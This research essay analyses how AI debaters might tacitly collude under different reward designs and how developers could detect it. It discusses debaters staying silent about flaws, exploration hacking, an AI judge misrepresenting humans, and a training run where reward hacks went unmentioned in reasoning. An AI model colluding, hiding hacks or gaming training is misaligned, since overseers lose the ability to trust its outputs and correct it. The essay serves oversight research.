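In the second row, both debaters do better if Bob leaves out the explanation, so the penalty gives them a small common interest in omitting it. Adding the deduction to Alice's score restores the fixed total, but Bob would still leave out the explanation, and Alice would have a reason to write solutions that take many words to refute.

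Developers could instead cut off any text beyond the limit, which leaves the rewards unchanged but still keeps Bob from finishing his point. There is no sign that the penalties made DeepMind's debaters cooperate, since Bob rarely conceded by the end of training.

### Three or more debaters

With three players, a fixed total no longer prevents two of them from gaining together. In chess tournaments, for example, each game is worth one point, which the players split if they draw. Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, analysed championship chess from 1940 to 1978 to test whether Soviet players drew with one another on purpose to save their effort for everyone else. They found that the results fitted such collusion and did not fit honest competition. In their simulations of five major qualifying tournaments, the Soviet players had a 60% chance of winning all five with collusion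 and a 25% chance without it.

Such opportunities are common. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random. In 54% of them, one player's fixed behaviour could leave the other two with something to gain by cooperating but also a reason not to.

In one of their games, three players each pick one of two colours. A player who picks differently from the other two gets nothing, and the others get 1/2 each. If all three match, each gets 1/3. Suppose Carol always picks red. Alice and Bob do best if both pick blue, but if only one of them picks blue, that player gets nothing.

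Learners trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did not form this alliance. Unless they started in it, both ended up picking red, because even a small chance that the partner would pick red made blue the worse choice. Hughes and colleagues got learners to form alliances in a related economic game by letting them sign contracts. Debaters cannot sign contracts, but they may not need them, since the shared lie in Sornwanee's three-debater model holds without any.

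The simplest remedy is to use two debaters. Irving and colleagues also suggested a version with a new pair at every step, in which the judge decides who won each exchange. Each pair's rewards add up to zero, and a debater has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier debater on the same side. But judging an exchange in the middle of a debate may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

An AI judge could become the third player. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that imitates human judges might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. DeepMind's judge received no training and no reward, so the experiments gave it no incentive to collude.

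### What "locally" rules out

DeepMind's 2026 position is that debate can prevent collusion from developing but may not stop models that already collude. In their plain-language account, Kenton and colleagues write that AI systems that are already somewhat misaligned could easily work together to fool the judge. Debate training starts with models that do not yet collude and tries to train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". They therefore recommend training models for debate first, after which developers can occasionally run full debates on the finished models to catch bad behaviour.

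They do not define "locally", but it probably refers to behaviour close to a model's current behaviour, because reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps. If Bob usually points out flaws and becomes slightly less likely to do so, he loses votes, and training reverses the change. This reasoning does not cover very different behaviour, such as that of two models that have long kept quiet about each other's flaws.

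Suppose Bob raises the ring-road flaw with probability q and gains 0.05 whenever he does. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average push towards raising it more often is 0.05 × q × (1 − q). At q = 0.5 the push is 0.0125. At q = 0.01 it is about 25 times weaker, and at q = 0 it is zero. The opposed reward can therefore keep Bob raising the flaw if he already does so often, yet have no effect if he never raises it.

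A capable model might keep q at zero on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a well-rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. Training may then appear to have finished at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help, even though a very different strategy would earn more. Buhl and colleagues' safety argument depends on evidence that the model has not done this, and they say they do not yet know how to get it.

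One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing about as well as she could. Another proposal is to continue debate training after deployment, because a model that debated honestly in training might otherwise stop doing so.

### What a shared term would make worse

Adding a shared reward term can make a debater stay silent when these weaknesses alone would not. In the earlier example, pointing out the ring-road flaw gained Bob 0.05 and lowered consensus by 0.10. If speaking also loses him 0.03 on a hidden aim he shares with Alice, he still gains 0.02 under opposed rewards. A consensus bonus with a weight of 0.25 takes away another 0.025, leaving him with a loss of 0.005, although neither the hidden aim nor the bonus alone would have been enough to silence him.

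With the bonus, both debaters in the simulation example can expect to gain even if they hold the same beliefs. Judges who all follow one simulation will usually be unanimous. If both debaters give it a 50% chance of supporting the ban, each expects 0.5 plus the bonus of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a debate that splits the panel. The bonus also makes tampering more attractive, since a false consensus score would raise both rewards. Among three debaters, a bonus for agreeing with another debater would directly reward two of them for forming an alliance. A hidden aim that affects neither votes nor consensus would be just as hard to remove as before.

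The effect on DeepMind's argument depends on the size of the bonus. Without the hidden aim, Bob still breaks even at a weight of 0.5. Below that weight, if Bob is outspoken when training starts, he stays outspoken. Above it, even a small step towards silence raises his reward, so starting with debaters who do not collude no longer prevents collusion.

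## Using consensus and stability without paying debaters for them

Developers can use a label-free measure in three ways. They can add it to both debaters' rewards, which gives Alice and Bob a common interest in a high score. They can use it to divide a fixed total reward between them. Or they can look at it after the debate and keep it out of the rewards.

### Dividing a fixed reward

If Alice receives g(v) and Bob receives 1 − g(v), their rewards add up to 1 for any function g, so no joint plan can raise both rewards. The ordinary rule is g(v) = v, but g may also depend on how much the judges agree.

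Suppose the developers want a divided panel to count for less. They can start both debaters at one half and multiply the winner's lead by the consensus score:

g(v) = 0.5 + (v − 0.5) × |2v − 1|

If Alice wins seven of ten votes, v is 0.7 and consensus is 0.4. Her reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58, and Bob's is 0.42. If the vote is unanimous, the winner still gets the full reward of 1.

With an additive consensus bonus, a losing debater can do better by losing more clearly. Under this rule Bob always gains from another vote, although some votes are worth much more than others:

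| Votes for Bob | Ordinary reward | Reward with scaled stakes | Gain from the latest vote with scaled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

When Bob explains the rush-hour queue and turns a nine-to-one defeat into a six-to-four defeat, he gains 0.30, the same as under the ordinary rule. But he can also divide the judges by confusing them, and a quibble that wins over a single judge now gains him 0.18 instead of 0.10. This is not collusion, because Alice loses whatever Bob gains, so she has an incentive to clear up the confusion. That incentive weakens as the panel nears an even split, where winning back a vote is worth only 0.02. If the judges are evenly divided from the start, as they may be on a question of values, neither debater has much reason to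 argue.

The rule also changes which debater gains from gambling. Irving and colleagues worried that a losing debater would risk a misleading argument. Bob's reward is 0.42 with three certain votes, but averages 0.34 if he takes a gamble that leaves him with either one vote or five, so he avoids it. The same gamble would raise Alice's average reward from 0.58 to 0.66.

Developers could instead multiply the lead by a verdict-stability score between 0 and 1. At v = 0.7, Bob would earn 0.30 if the stability score were 1 and 0.42 if it were 0.4. He could therefore earn more by making the verdict less stable, even if he won no more votes.

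Kovařík and Carey suggest exploring another way to divide a fixed total, though they do not analyse it. Each debater's share would be inversely proportional to the distance between their answer and the judge's final belief. If Alice is 0.01 away and Bob is 0.03 away, Alice would receive three quarters of the reward. Kovařík and Carey's own rule would give her an advantage of only 0.02. The variant therefore makes tiny differences in distance matter much more.

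### Letting the majority nominate an answer

Majority-vote training taught one model to answer 0 to everything. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common answer only as a candidate to be checked. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a separate system tries to prove the most common answer in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the proof succeeds, every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

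If the proof attempt fails, the answer may still be correct, but it earns no credit for being popular. The solutions instead receive rewards that add up to zero. Suppose five solutions answer B, two answer D and one answers E. With the experiments' settings, each B solution receives about −0.002, each D solution +0.108, and the E solution −0.204. The majority is barely penalized, and the more popular of the other two answers gains, so the method still rewards a kind of agreement.

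Chen and colleagues compared several ways of treating unproved majorities. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability:

| Training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved majority earns full reward | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| No reward without a proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
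| Majority voting without proofs | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The apparently strong evidence in the first row against rewarding unproved majorities is puzzling. If a majority earns the full reward whether or not the proof succeeds, the rewards should be the same as in ordinary majority voting, which did much better on both Qwen models. Chance or some other difference between the runs must explain part of the gap. It is safer to compare JURY-RL with ordinary majority voting, which it beats by 0.9 to 2.8 points.

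The proof system also makes mistakes, mostly when it translates a problem into Lean. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for an AI judge.

For the car ban, a traffic simulation could serve the same purpose as the proof on the question about the queue. No test could settle how much inconvenience cleaner air is worth, so rewarding the more popular minority answer to that question would only favour the second most common opinion.

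### Keeping the measure out of training

A measure can be useful without affecting rewards. After training, developers can run a full debate before a panel and pass split verdicts to a person. If the judges split six to four over the carer who visits several patients a day, the council learns it has to settle that point itself. The 2018 convergence check also works this way.

Kovařík and Carey describe a stopping rule of this kind for debates in which each fact is independent evidence. They measure the judge's belief in log-odds, so the effects of separate facts add up. Suppose Alice leads by 1.2, Bob's last fact moved the judge's belief by 0.3, and he has three turns left. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, Bob can move the belief by at most another 0.9, so Alice will win and the debate can stop.

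The rule does not suit every argument. Bob needs several steps to explain the rush-hour flaw, and the judges may not see why it matters until the last one. A rule based on his early statements could stop the debate just before that step.

Consensus and stability also describe only the verdict. An honest winner may still have a hidden aim, so Holland and colleagues want developers to evaluate what the transcript conveys as well as whether the verdict is correct.

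### How selection brings the pressure back

Keeping a measure out of the reward formula does not help much if developers then use it to choose models. Kenton and colleagues note that without an answer key, developers can't identify the most accurate checkpoint, or saved version of the model. Developers will therefore be tempted to choose by consensus, which is easy to compute for every checkpoint.

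Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing debaters that keep quiet about difficult flaws, and that these debaters always get the most unanimous verdicts. If a developer does ten runs and keeps the one with the highest consensus, the chance of ending up with a silent pair rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Opposed rewards don't prevent this, because the developer's way of choosing a run favours silent debaters.

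The same can happen when developers choose the debate rules. If they try word limits of 50, 100 and 150 and keep the one with the steadiest verdicts, they may end up with 50, where the verdicts are steady because Bob can't explain the queue in so few words.

A measure can also leak into training through data cleaning. Suppose a program discards every debate in which fewer than eight of ten judges agree. The rewards in each remaining debate still add up to 1, but Bob never learns from the discarded ones that explaining the queue won him three more votes.

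Developers can limit the problem by fixing the length of training in advance and reading transcripts when the consensus score is unusual. If they must use one measure to choose between models, they should test the chosen model with a different one.

A small Google run is an example of what happens when a measure is used in training. Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about this run, in which training put direct pressure on that reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

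Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the written reasoning would have thought hacking was declining. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the direct pressure caused the change.

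This run had one model and no debate, so it isn't a case of collusion. But rewarding debaters for judge consensus could spoil consensus as a measure in much the same way, by removing the visible disagreement and leaving the flaw in place. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

### Planting a flaw that both debaters know

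Bob's silence about a flaw is hard to interpret, because he may have missed it. To avoid this problem, developers can plant a flaw in the proposal, tell both debaters about it privately, and count how often either of them mentions it to the judge.

Bob might still stay silent because he expects that the judges won't understand. The test therefore needs two training runs with the same private note, one with opposed rewards and one with a consensus bonus. If Bob exposes 60% of the planted flaws in the first run and 20% in the second, neither ignorance nor the wording of the note can easily explain the gap. Distinguishing a difference between 60% and 50% from chance would take about 200 test debates per run.

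The test in this form is a proposal. In a related experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with an answer key, and he had trouble convincing the judge. This shows why silence alone does not prove collusion.

The results are more informative when read alongside the debaters' total reward. In the car-ban example with a consensus bonus of weight 0.6, the two rewards add up to 1.24 when Bob explains the queue and 1.96 when he doesn't. If he explains it in 80% of debates early in training and 10% later on, the average total rises from 1.38 to 1.89. A rise in total reward while the share of exposed flaws falls this sharply would be strong evidence of tacit collusion. If exposure rose together with the total, the debaters would probably just be explaining things better.

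Tracking the debaters' total reward in this way is also a proposal, though Kenton and colleagues observed a one-player version of the signal when Alice trained without an opponent and her reward rose as her accuracy fell. The total is informative only when the reward contains a shared term. With opposed rewards, the total stays at 1 apart from penalties, so it would not reveal debaters who keep quiet because of a hidden aim.

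Developers should not then reward Bob for finding the planted flaws, because he could learn to recognise how testers write them and ignore other flaws.

### Changing the opponent or the judge

If Alice has come to rely on Bob's silence, she should do badly against an opponent who never learned it. A poor result alone could simply mean that the outsider is a better critic, so developers would also need an Alice trained with opposed rewards. Suppose the vote shares were:

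| How Alice was trained | Against her usual Bob | Against an outside critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed rewards | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Consensus bonus | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The first Alice does 0.10 worse against the outsider, and the second does 0.30 worse. The extra 0.20 would suggest that the second Alice's usual opponent had been letting her mistakes pass.

Researchers have tried parts of this. Kenton and colleagues paired Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, but versions so close together would probably share any habit of silence. Liao and colleagues tested their negotiating models against GPT-4. Using an outsider specifically to look for collusion between trained debaters is still only a proposal.

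A stronger judge who never sets the rewards can help distinguish collusion from ordinary deception. Developers would ask this judge for two verdicts, one after reading the debate and one after studying the question alone. If the stronger judge reads the debate and rejects a verdict that the usual judge accepted, one debater has probably exploited a weakness of the usual judge. If both judges agree after reading the debate but the stronger judge finds a serious flaw when working alone, both debaters may have kept that flaw out of the debate.

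Using a stronger judge in this way is also a proposal. Kenton and colleagues checked their judge against an answer key instead, and left questions without one to future work. A stronger judge can make the same mistakes as the usual judge, and on the part of the car ban question that depends on values, a different verdict may only reflect different values.

### Looking inside the models

Developers could also look for collusion using probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a model's activations. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested probes on simulated committees of three to eight AI agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards the worse option.

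Earlier probes had seemed almost perfect, but in those tests every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were given the instruction but refused it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input.

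The timing of the check also matters. A simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the discussion did not help much either, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for that option in public.

Tacit collusion involves no instruction, so the most relevant results come from agents that received no instruction or could choose whether to follow one. When all the agents received the same instruction and chose freely whether to follow it, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the agents' weights and left it out of the prompts, probes scored 0.995. This is encouraging, although the probes may have detected some other trace of that training. Debaters that gradually learn to stay silent because it earns slightly more reward may never represent a goal of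 colluding, in which case a probe would have no such goal to find.
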